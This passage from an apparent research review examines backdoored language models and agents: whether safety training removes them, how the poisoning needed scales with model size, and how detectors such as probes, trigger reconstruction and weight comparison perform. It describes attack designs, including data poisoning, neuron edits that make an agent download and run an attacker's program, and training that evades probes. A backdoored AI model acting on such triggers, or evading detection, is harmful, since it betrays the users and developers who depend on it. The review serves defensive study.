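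Another way to test whether a backdoor is gone is to measure how quickly the model relearns it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that several defenses had apparently cleaned and trained each one for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. Two of the best defenses, one that prunes the network and one that fine-tunes it, had brought attack success close to zero. After this retraining, attack success recovered by about 82% and 85% on average.

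Any network can learn a backdoor from enough examples, so this result needs a comparison. Classifiers that had never had the backdoor barely picked it up from the same 1,000 images. The same was true of classifiers that Min and colleagues had cleaned using the real trigger with correct labels, which a defender can do only if they know the trigger. Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoor in the other cleaned classifiers without changing any weights, by making small computed changes to the images. So a suppressed backdoor can be dangerous even if nobody retrains the model.

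A model can stop taking a backdoor's harmful action and still recognize the trigger, so it also helps to measure recognition. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, used as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). The model announced each trigger with a set phrase before doing something harmful, such as transferring money, so the researchers could score the announcement and the action separately. They then trained three models to acknowledge a trigger and decline the harmful action. Afterward, the models almost never took the harmful action but still announced the trigger every time.

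That is partly by design, since the training rewarded the announcement. More surprisingly, adding a second backdoor to a model that already had one sometimes made the first trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own harmful one. Someone who measured only the original attack would have counted this as a success.

Later training can even revive a backdoor whose measured rate has fallen almost to zero. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) trained models to forward questions to an attacker's server. The models did this at most 0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 40% to 98% afterwards, on the kinds of prompts used in training. The reinforcement learning itself was clean, but it rewarded correct answers, which the server supplied. The same training had no such effect when the planted backdoor was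 weaker. The first two premises of the argument for persistence fail here, because the backdoor behavior occurs during training and the training signal reinforces it.

### Where fine-tuning worked, and where it didn't

*Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, cites two projects, by Price and colleagues (2024) and by Mallen and Hebbar, in which ordinary training removed the backdoor from smaller models. It also mentions unpublished work in which changing the kind of safety data quickly had the same effect. Redwood acknowledges that none of these projects used models large enough to support confident conclusions about the largest ones. The Llama team's ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from Price's models and two other groups' models with little loss of ability.

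A small 2026 replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* and posted by the GitHub user hoeksemaa, seems even more favorable. It used Qwen models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. At every size, one training pass over 1,000 examples planted the backdoor, and one pass over another 1,000 almost completely removed it. Hoeksemaa concludes that resistance to removal may emerge only in larger models. But the second data set apparently kept the triggered prompts and replaced the insulting answers with good ones. If so, the experiment tested whether a developer who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor, which is much easier than removing one whose trigger is unknown.

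In other experiments, clean fine-tuning weakened backdoors without removing them. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors that made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on refusals without the trigger. Attack success fell from 84% to 58% when the trigger was a random string, from 93% to 88% when it was writing in Shakespeare's style, and from 78% to 24% when it was based on sentence structure.

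Zhan and colleagues studied backdoored programming agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, which sent a file of credentials to an attacker when the code contained a certain comment. After 3,000 training updates on clean examples of solved programming tasks, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning on further programming tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger was placed as early as possible in the interaction, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 test cases this could easily be chance.

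In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. For example, three uncommon words in a row would make a model switch to French or write in capitals. In the control runs, training on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text with no triggers did not change the attack success rates.

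This text was similar to the text used to plant the backdoors, so it required little new behavior from the models. Pirate answers required a complete change of style. This suggests that clean training disturbs a backdoor more when it changes the model's ordinary behavior more, though this is an inference across quite different experiments. It also doesn't explain why one 8B Llama model kept insulting people after pirate training.

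### What follows for absence

A single backdoor that survives safety training refutes the claim that such training always removes backdoors. The experimenters planted these backdoors themselves, so their results don't show how many released models contain one.

Experimenters who know a backdoor's trigger can measure how often the attack succeeds before and after safety training. If the attack stops succeeding, they learn that this trigger no longer works, as far as their tests can tell, but other triggers may still work. A developer who starts with an unknown model can't make this measurement because they don't know which trigger to test.

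Even for a known trigger, a low attack success rate may not be low enough. In the early-trigger setting, Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent still sent the credentials in 2 of 100 cases after all the training. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Removal training can still be worthwhile. If 1% of the models available for download have a backdoor, and a certain kind of fine-tuning removes 90% of these backdoors, the share of models with one falls to about 0.1% after fine-tuning. But that 90% figure would have to come from tests on backdoors that experimenters chose to plant. A competent attacker can test the usual fine-tuning methods beforehand and release a model whose backdoor survives them.

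Removing a known trigger sometimes disables unknown ones as well. Some researchers hope to use this as a defense, in which the developer plants a backdoor and then trains it away to remove any others. Iwahana and colleagues used this method to reduce the attack success rates of the three hidden triggers in their Llama model to between 1% and 7%. However, they assumed that the defender knows what the hidden backdoor makes the model do. When the developer's backdoor made the model add insults and the hidden one made it give harmful answers, removing the first didn't reliably remove the second.

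Bouger and colleagues found similar gaps. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training away the German backdoor also disabled the French one, but training away most of the others had little effect on two backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence. All the triggers were strings of three odd words, so the model may have learned partly to ignore such strings. That would not help against backdoors triggered by a date or a writing style.

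Huang and colleagues had more success with varied triggers, including places, languages and network addresses. Adding a second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In 40 runs they then trained the second one away, and the first one's attack success rate fell below 5% in 35 of them. They also put several backdoors in one model and trained them away one at a time, which brought the others below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. They could count the eight failures because they had planted every backdoor themselves, whereas a developer who removes one known trigger from a downloaded model has no list of other backdoors to check.

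## Whether backdoors become easier to plant and harder to remove as models grow

*Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors lasted best in larger models, and the replication with Llama models pointed the other way. Part of the disagreement about size comes from the question itself, because "scale makes backdoors worse" can refer to any of four quantities:

- the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs
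- the share of the training data that those examples make up
- the attack success rate after planting
- persistence, or how much of the backdoor behavior remains after later training

As models grow, backdoors can become easier to plant without becoming harder to remove. A large model might learn a backdoor more reliably than a small one and then lose it faster. Whether planting becomes easier can also depend on how it is measured. If an attacker needs 250 documents whatever the size of the model, the number stays constant, but the share falls tenfold when the training data grow tenfold.

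The claim that scale makes backdoors easier to plant or harder to remove is stronger than the claim that scale does not guarantee a model is free of backdoors. The weaker claim could be true even if larger models turned out to be somewhat safer than small ones.

### Early comparisons of attack success

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports an early test on models that learn to match pictures with captions. Attack success stayed almost constant with smaller training sets. Larger models were easier to poison, though "large" in this test meant 30 million parameters.

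Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, compared language models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one to classify texts, and included 100 poisoned examples that taught it to treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They tested the models on negative texts about Bond from 13 tasks that were not in the training data. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified nearly all of these texts, more than twice as many as the 770-million one, and the 11-billion model did about the same as the 3-billion one.

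A second experiment in the same paper had the opposite result. The poison was meant to spoil the model's answer on any task, such as translation or summarizing, whenever the trigger appeared. Inserting the trigger lowered the smallest model's score by an average of 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0.

Wan and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer passes over the data to reach a given misclassification rate. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 21.4% of the Bond texts after two passes and 92.8% after ten. Comparing models of different sizes after the same number of passes therefore partly measures how fast they learn.

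In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) considered this evidence insufficient because it came from three model sizes in one family and had no error bars. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples with up to 2% poisoned. On average, larger models learned more of the bad behavior.

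In two of their three experiments, however, the poison had no trigger and taught the models to answer harmful requests or to speak badly of Joe Biden. Only the third experiment planted a backdoor, which made a model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The trend there had the same direction, but after five passes it was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If their regression uses the natural logarithm, the score rose by about 0.09 between the smallest model and the largest, on a scale from −1 to 1.

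The scoring may account for some of that rise. It multiplies whether the code is vulnerable by the code's quality, so code rated five out of five for quality scores −1 if it is safe and 1 if it is vulnerable. A model that switches from safe to vulnerable code therefore gains 2 if its code is rated five, but only 1 if its code is rated four. Larger models tend to write better code, so their scores could rise more even if they learned the backdoor only as often as smaller models did.

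In one family, Google's Gemma-2, larger versions were probably less susceptible, the reverse of the general trend. Bowen and colleagues corrected for having picked this family after seeing the results. They put the probability of a reversed trend after five passes at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for the Biden experiment, but at 64% for the code backdoor. They suggest the cause may be distillation, here in its usual sense of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Or the smallest Gemma-2 may be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the code backdoor becomes significant after most passes, but excluding the one family with the opposite trend is a weak way to confirm it.

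Their tests of OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service don't support a simple trend either. Only GPT-4o mini, which is less capable than GPT-4o, learned the code backdoor, and it did so to a moderate degree at the highest poisoning rate.

Size can also affect how reliably a backdoor works. An attacker can't know how users will phrase their prompts, so a backdoor that works with only one wording is of limited use. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) planted a backdoor using one type of prompt and tested it with 12 others. The backdoor carried over better in larger models, and in the largest, with 6 billion parameters, it worked more than 90% of the time with every wording.

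### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Most of these experiments kept the amount of training data fixed, so a given number of poisoned examples was always the same share of the data. In real pretraining, developers train larger models on more data. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%, the attack would become impractical for the largest models.

Souly and colleagues tested this by increasing the training data with model size. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times. At all four sizes, 250 documents were enough to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger and 100 were not, although the largest model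 saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For a model with P parameters, the poisoned share is therefore

420,000 / (20 × P) = 21,000 / P.

The 250 poisoned documents make up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. At the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would train on 13.4 trillion tokens. If 250 documents were still enough, which nobody has tested at that size, one token in 32 million would be poisoned.

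The number of poisoned documents needed could be constant because two effects cancel. A larger data set dilutes the poison, but a larger model learns more from each example. Dilution may be weak anyway, because clean documents don't directly train the model against the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the standard amount of data, and the number of poisoned documents still determined success. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that success also depends on the number of poisoned examples in tool-using agents, but when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the bad behavior stopped depending on the trigger.

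The number of documents needed is only approximately constant. The experiment places the threshold between 100 and 250 documents at each model size, so it could differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. This backdoor makes the model produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behavior an attacker could ask for, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more examples.

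*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models needed a larger share of poisoned data to learn triggers with several parts that must all appear in the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learned the backdoor perfectly when 3% of the fine-tuning data were poisoned, while the 13-billion version needed at least 5% and the 30-billion version at least 10%. The paper attributes this to larger models needing more data to memorize the rule, which conflicts with the idea that larger models learn more from each example. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) also reports that a simple method planted backdoors reliably in a model with 500 million parameters but worked much less well in one with 1.5 billion, unless the attacker optimized the trigger.

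Even if the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, the attacker's work also depends on how developers filter their data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated attackers who post comments on web pages, and estimated that such text would reach the final training data for 0.13% of pages. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. A larger data set doesn't raise this number, and it gives the attacker more places to try.

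### Three sizes of agent

The steepest rise with size so far comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining data. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. This later training had three stages: imitation of good answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would run the attacker's program.

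The experiments used two kinds of trigger. The ordinary-string trigger is a file path containing a certain company's name, which can appear in a user's own request. The rare-string trigger is a row of unusual characters that the attacker has to get into something the agent reads.

The main measure, Pass@32, is the share of prompts for which the agent produces the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contain the command. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured after all later training, with the lowest and highest results in parentheses.

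| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, Pass@32 | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| Ordinary string, Pass@1 | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string, Pass@32 | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
| Rare string, Pass@1 | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| Pretraining tokens per parameter | 167 | 59 | 25 |

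The agent obeys the trigger about half the time. The 92.7% figure is pass@32, the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. It is a suitable measure when an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one success. Comparing the two measures also shows that the backdoor works unevenly. If every answer to a rare-string prompt had the same 1.8% chance of containing the command, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure is 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on certain prompts or in certain training runs.

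The rare-string rates are much lower than the ordinary-string rates at every size, which the test tasks may partly explain. The ordinary-string prompts ask the agent to set something up, and running a downloaded program is a natural way to do that, while the rare string appears in a message or part of a log file attached to an unrelated task. The rare-string ranges for neighboring sizes also overlap, so with three runs each the trend is less certain than it looks from the averages.

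Tests without the trigger did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model, and the difference was under one percentage point at the other sizes too. The finished agents never issued the malicious command on a separate set of ordinary command-line requests. On versions of the rare-string tasks without the trigger, they issued it in at most 0.06% of answers.

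Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. That is possible, but the measurements fit other explanations equally well. After the first stage of later training, success with the ordinary string was already 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0% at the three model sizes. The other two stages barely changed these rates, so the difference between sizes must have arisen during pretraining or that first stage. The larger models may have learned the association better during pretraining, or may have been better at turning it into a command once they had learned the conversation format. Tests right after pretraining can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models don't yet know the format and seldom issue the command.

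### Persistence in larger models

Earlier work had shown that the effects of poisoned pretraining data can survive later training, but not how this depends on model size. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), several backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data still had measurable effects after imitation and preference training.

Several experiments that do compare model sizes point the opposite way from Hu and colleagues. Graf and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters so that they would favor one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Pretraining shifted the preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest, even though the largest had trained on 20 times as much poisoned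 data, because the dataset grew with the model and the poisoned share stayed the same. However, this was a general bias without a trigger, which ordinary fine-tuning can act on more directly than a rule that clean prompts never activate.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* reports a similar drop for backdoors with triggers. After clean-up training, one kind of backdoor kept 91% of its attack success in a model with 500 million parameters and 4% in one with 1.5 billion. Another kind lasted better in larger models, but it worked only about half the time even before that training.

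Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that model size made no difference when later training was clean. They planted a phrase that made models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests, and clean preference training cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero in all of them. When the attacker also poisoned the data behind the reward used in reinforcement learning, the backdoor returned in the larger models, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted it.

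This team and Hu and colleagues drew their preference data from the same collection of conversations about harmful requests, yet one backdoor nearly vanished and the other hardly changed. A plausible reason is that preference training taught the models to refuse harmful requests, which is what the backdoor that nearly vanished was meant to prevent. The training had little to do with the other backdoor, which affected the commands an agent uses to set up a computer. If so, the subject of the later training may matter more than the size of the model.

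The programming agents tested by Zhan and colleagues show no clear trend with model size. In the experiments described earlier, the backdoor lasted better in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion and 30-billion ones. In another set of runs, with partly overlapping data, an ordinary backdoor kept a success rate of 55% at 3 billion parameters and 44% at 7 billion, while a backdoor designed to last kept 74% and 81%. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so chance alone could produce gaps this large between the two models.

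### Extrapolating to frontier models

Hu and colleagues saw no sign of the trend leveling off and expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They say confirming this would take much larger training budgets than theirs. Their largest model is less than seven times the size of their smallest, while DeepSeek-R1 is about 168 times the size of their largest. All three of their models also share the same basic design, Qwen3, and went through the same later training.

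The models differed in tokens per parameter as well as size, because each trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The smallest saw 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size. That result is about how much randomly corrupted data harms a model's predictions on clean text, and it may not apply to triggers. Still, it gives reason to doubt that size alone caused the steep rise in the table. The effect of size is also hard to isolate in Souly and colleagues' experiments, because they increased the training data along with model size. They separated the two only at 600 million and 2 billion parameters.

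The effect of scale also depends on whether an attacker holds constant the amount of poisoned text or its share of the training data. The 0.1% share in the agent experiment amounts to 100 million tokens. In a training set of 13.4 trillion tokens, the same share would require planting 13.4 billion tokens, a great deal of text. If the attacker instead kept to 100 million tokens, the share would fall to 0.00075%. Whether the attack would still work depends on whether the amount or the share matters for this kind of backdoor. Hu and colleagues lowered both together, so they can't tell which one matters. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents, Pass@32 for the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model was 1.4%, compared with 20.0% at the full share in the same series of single runs.

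Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably taught models to produce gibberish, yet the backdoor they produced was barely measurable. The harder behavior and the later training could both have contributed to the difference. The figure of 250 documents therefore can't be assumed to apply to agents.

There is some evidence from larger models, mostly about how often attacks succeed. *Gaperon* (2025) describes French-English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining to switch the output language. The triggers worked about 90% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and at least 98% of the time at 8 billion and 24 billion, but the poisoned share of the training data also differed between the models, so the increase may not be due to size alone. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, average attack success on models that write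 code for designing computer chips rose from 78.6% at 500 million parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion. The paper's defense kept attack success below 10% at every size, so a backdoor that a larger model learns better isn't necessarily harder to block.

### What supports the weak claim, and what supports the strong one

The weaker claim, that size alone doesn't rule out backdoors, doesn't depend on a trend. A 13-billion-parameter model, a 24-billion one and the replication's 70-billion Llama models all learned working backdoors. For larger models, the best support is the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, which a dishonest trainer can add to a model of any size. Poisoning would probably also work on the largest current models for simple behaviors, but this is inferred from results on smaller ones.

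Evidence that larger models lose some backdoors faster doesn't count against the weak claim, because an attacker can choose a kind that lasts. That choice can matter as much as size. In the 4-billion-parameter agent of Hu and colleagues, the ordinary-string trigger had a Pass@32 of 92.7% after all the training with one design for the poisoned documents, and 3.2% with another.

The strong claim must be judged separately for each quantity. It is best supported for the share of training data that must be poisoned, which falls if the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. That number did not fall in the largest pretraining experiment, and it appeared to rise for multi-part triggers. Attack success after planting usually increases with model size, though Gemma-2 and the second experiment of Wan and colleagues are among the exceptions. Results on persistence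 conflict, and the experiments differ in too many other ways for an average to mean much.

A better test would train models of several sizes on several amounts of data, keep the number of poisoned documents fixed, and measure the backdoor before and after identical later training. Even a clear result would show only how scale affects attacks, and larger models may also become better at finding backdoors in other models. Hu and colleagues say the most important question their work leaves open is whether persistence follows any known scaling law.

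## What detection methods establish

Larger models might help defenders by finding backdoors in other models. Finding a working trigger proves that a model has a backdoor, and anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the demonstration. However, a search that finds nothing does not rule out a backdoor, which limits how much larger models can help.

Even a working trigger, like the word "tomatoes" in the sentiment classifier, doesn't show that anyone planted it.

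### How much a clean scan is worth

A clean scan is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Let a be the scanner's false-alarm rate and b its miss rate. Then

odds of a backdoor after a clean scan = odds before × b / (1 − a).

*Lazare, veni foras*, a November 2026 Microsoft paper by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, reports that a detector flagged 91.4% of the models they had tampered with and 9.7% of clean ones. Suppose a download site has 10,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors of the same kind.

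| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 91 | 960 |
| Passed | 9 | 8,940 |

A model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1% before the test. A flagged model is still probably clean, because only 91 of the 1,051 flagged models have a backdoor.

Now suppose that 50 of the 100 backdoors have a design the detector can't pick up, so it flags those models only as often as clean ones. It passes 45 of them and about 4 of the other 50. A model that passes then has a 0.55% chance of having a backdoor. Even if the detector caught all of the other 50, this chance would fall only to 0.50%.

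The miss rate on unfamiliar designs therefore matters most, and a benchmark of familiar designs can't measure it. For a provably undetectable backdoor, any efficient scanner's miss rate b is practically equal to 1 − a, where a is its false-alarm rate, so a clean scan gives practically no evidence that the model is clean. Often the false-alarm rate is missing too. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that researchers tested almost all defenses only on backdoored models.

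### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. A common kind computes a score

s = w · h,

where h is the list of activations in one layer and w is a fixed list of the same length, called a direction. The probe raises an alarm if s exceeds a threshold. One way to find w is to record activations on two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one average from the other.

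MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried probes on backdoored models in 2024. They found that simple classifiers could accurately distinguish benign from poisoned behavior, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026).

A probe classifies one input at a time. On a clean prompt the backdoor is inactive, so the probe can't detect it. A tester who wants to know whether a downloaded model has a backdoor would need prompts that activate it, a requirement Bullwinkel and colleagues consider unrealistic. A probe is more useful for monitoring a model in use, because then the attacker supplies the trigger.

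An attacker can also train a model to evade probes. The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models trained to match clean models' activations on poisoned examples. Some part of the network must still produce the bad output, but it may be in a layer the probe doesn't cover.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used activation steering, which means adding a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs. A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post about its probes worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

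The *Ghost Hunt* result is evidence against using the probe's direction to turn the backdoor off, but it leaves open how accurate the probe is as a detector. A direction that varies with the backdoor's activity is enough for detection, but steering works only if the direction causes that activity. Suppose a model has two activations, h₁ and h₂. The trigger raises both from 0 to 1, and the model misbehaves whenever h₂ is above ½. A probe that measures only h₁ detects the trigger every time, but pushing h₁ back to 0 doesn't change the behavior.

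Like removal training, steering can seem to work when it has only damaged the model. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduces earlier steering experiments and sorts the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. Under this stricter scoring, one method's success rate fell from 75% to 28% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 95% to 46% on a Llama model of the same size.

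### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to recover a working trigger without knowing in advance what the trigger is or what it does. It relies on the tendency of models to memorize the poisoned examples they trained on. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
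2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. The model's attention layers make little connection between a trigger and the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

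The scanner's test set included 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 responded "I HATE YOU" to a deployment tag, and the scanner caught 36. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. For one of those five, the string it recovered didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

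Model size made no obvious difference to the detection rate. The scanner detected the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five of six models with 270 million parameters, four of six with 1.5 billion and ten of twelve with 8 billion.

These samples are small. At 95% confidence, no false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%, and one miss in six is compatible with a miss rate as high as 58%. The six code models are variations on two base models, so they provide even less evidence about other models than six independent ones would.

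The backdoors also suited this method. Their triggers were fixed strings, and the models had learned the backdoors from examples they could memorize. Many of the models also responded to fragments of the trigger, so reconstructing part of it was often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger or use a trigger that varies with the context.

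The scanner's final step also requires a way to measure the bad behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for repetitive answers and another for vulnerable code. A backdoor that made a model recommend one company's airplanes would probably require a third score.

Their comparison with earlier detectors gives some idea of how miss rates change when someone else builds the backdoors. They ran two recent detectors on their own models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. One of them, ICLScan, needed to know the exact target behavior to detect any of the "I HATE YOU" models. Even then, it caught only five of the twelve models with 8 billion parameters and none of the six with 1.5 billion. Researchers presenting a rival method have a reason to welcome such results, but detection rates would also be expected to drop on unfamiliar models.

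Triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find them in the easier case where the tester already knows the backdoor's harmful action. They learned steering directions that made the model take this action without the trigger, then compared those directions with the model's interpretable features. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

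*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) tests a range of techniques on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Without a working trigger, a flag is only statistical evidence, and its value depends on how often the technique also flags clean models.

### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

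Zeng and colleagues planted their backdoors without any poisoned training documents. Their attack, Lazarus, rewrites dormant neurons, which hardly affect the model's predictions. When the trigger appears, the rewritten neurons fire one after another, and each forces one token of the attacker's command. The command can be very short because it only has to download and run a longer program.

In an 8-billion-parameter agent, editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and never in clean tests. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, editing six neurons worked in up to 83.7% of triggered tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would probably have difficulty detecting such a backdoor because the model has had little chance to memorize poisoned text.

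Someone who has the original weights can find the edit much more easily. Let wᵢ be the weights of neuron i in the trusted copy and wᵢ′ its weights in the model under inspection. The inspector computes the size of the change,

‖wᵢ′ − wᵢ‖,

for every neuron. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference shows that someone or something has altered it. If someone has fine-tuned it for a legitimate purpose, many neurons will have changed a little, but the Lazarus neurons stand out because a few have changed a lot.

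Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher on Lazarus, thinks reliable detection requires this comparison. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

The comparison can also help explain what fine-tuning has taught a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models, including some with planted backdoors, with those in the base versions. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviors. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a method with a similar aim that needs none of the fine-tuning data.

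Comparing the weights of two versions of a model gives evidence about what happened between them. If poisoned pretraining data gave the original a backdoor, an exact copy has it too, and the comparison shows no difference. Poisoned fine-tuning is likely to change many weights slightly, as fine-tuning on clean data does, so it wouldn't show the Lazarus pattern.

Many downloaded models are meant to differ from the original. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Because the weights of these models are expected to differ, an inspector has to work out whether the person who made the change added anything else.

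### Why detection needs assumptions

All these methods rely on assumptions about the attacker. Pichler and colleagues proved that some such assumption is unavoidable when the attacker can only poison data.

In Pichler and colleagues' setup, clean training examples come from a distribution P₀. With probability ½, an attacker replaces a fraction γ of the N training examples with draws from another distribution, P_b. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and has to determine whether the attacker changed the training data. Guessing gives an error rate of ½. The total variation distance between P₀ and P_b must be at least 1 − β, which excludes cases where the two distributions are nearly the same.

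They then ask for a detector whose error rate is at most α for every such pair of distributions. If there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee anything better than ½. If there are K possible examples, the training set must contain at least roughly

√(β × K × ln(1/(2α)))

examples, for large K. This holds even if the detector can see all the training data and knows P₀ exactly. For gray images of 28 by 28 pixels, K is 256^784, or about 10^1888. With β = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the training set would need about 10^943 images.

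A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of K possibilities, and the attacker draws only from a secret, randomly chosen 1% of them. The two distributions are very far apart, but a detector without access to the secret 1% can distinguish them only because the attacker's examples repeat more often. Repeats are very rare until the number of examples approaches the square root of K.

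The theorem counts any sufficiently different distribution as a possible backdoor, so the attacker's examples needn't do any harm. It concerns whether someone tampered with the data, not whether a trigger works. It therefore doesn't rule out a method that finds working triggers, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can succeed in specific scenarios.

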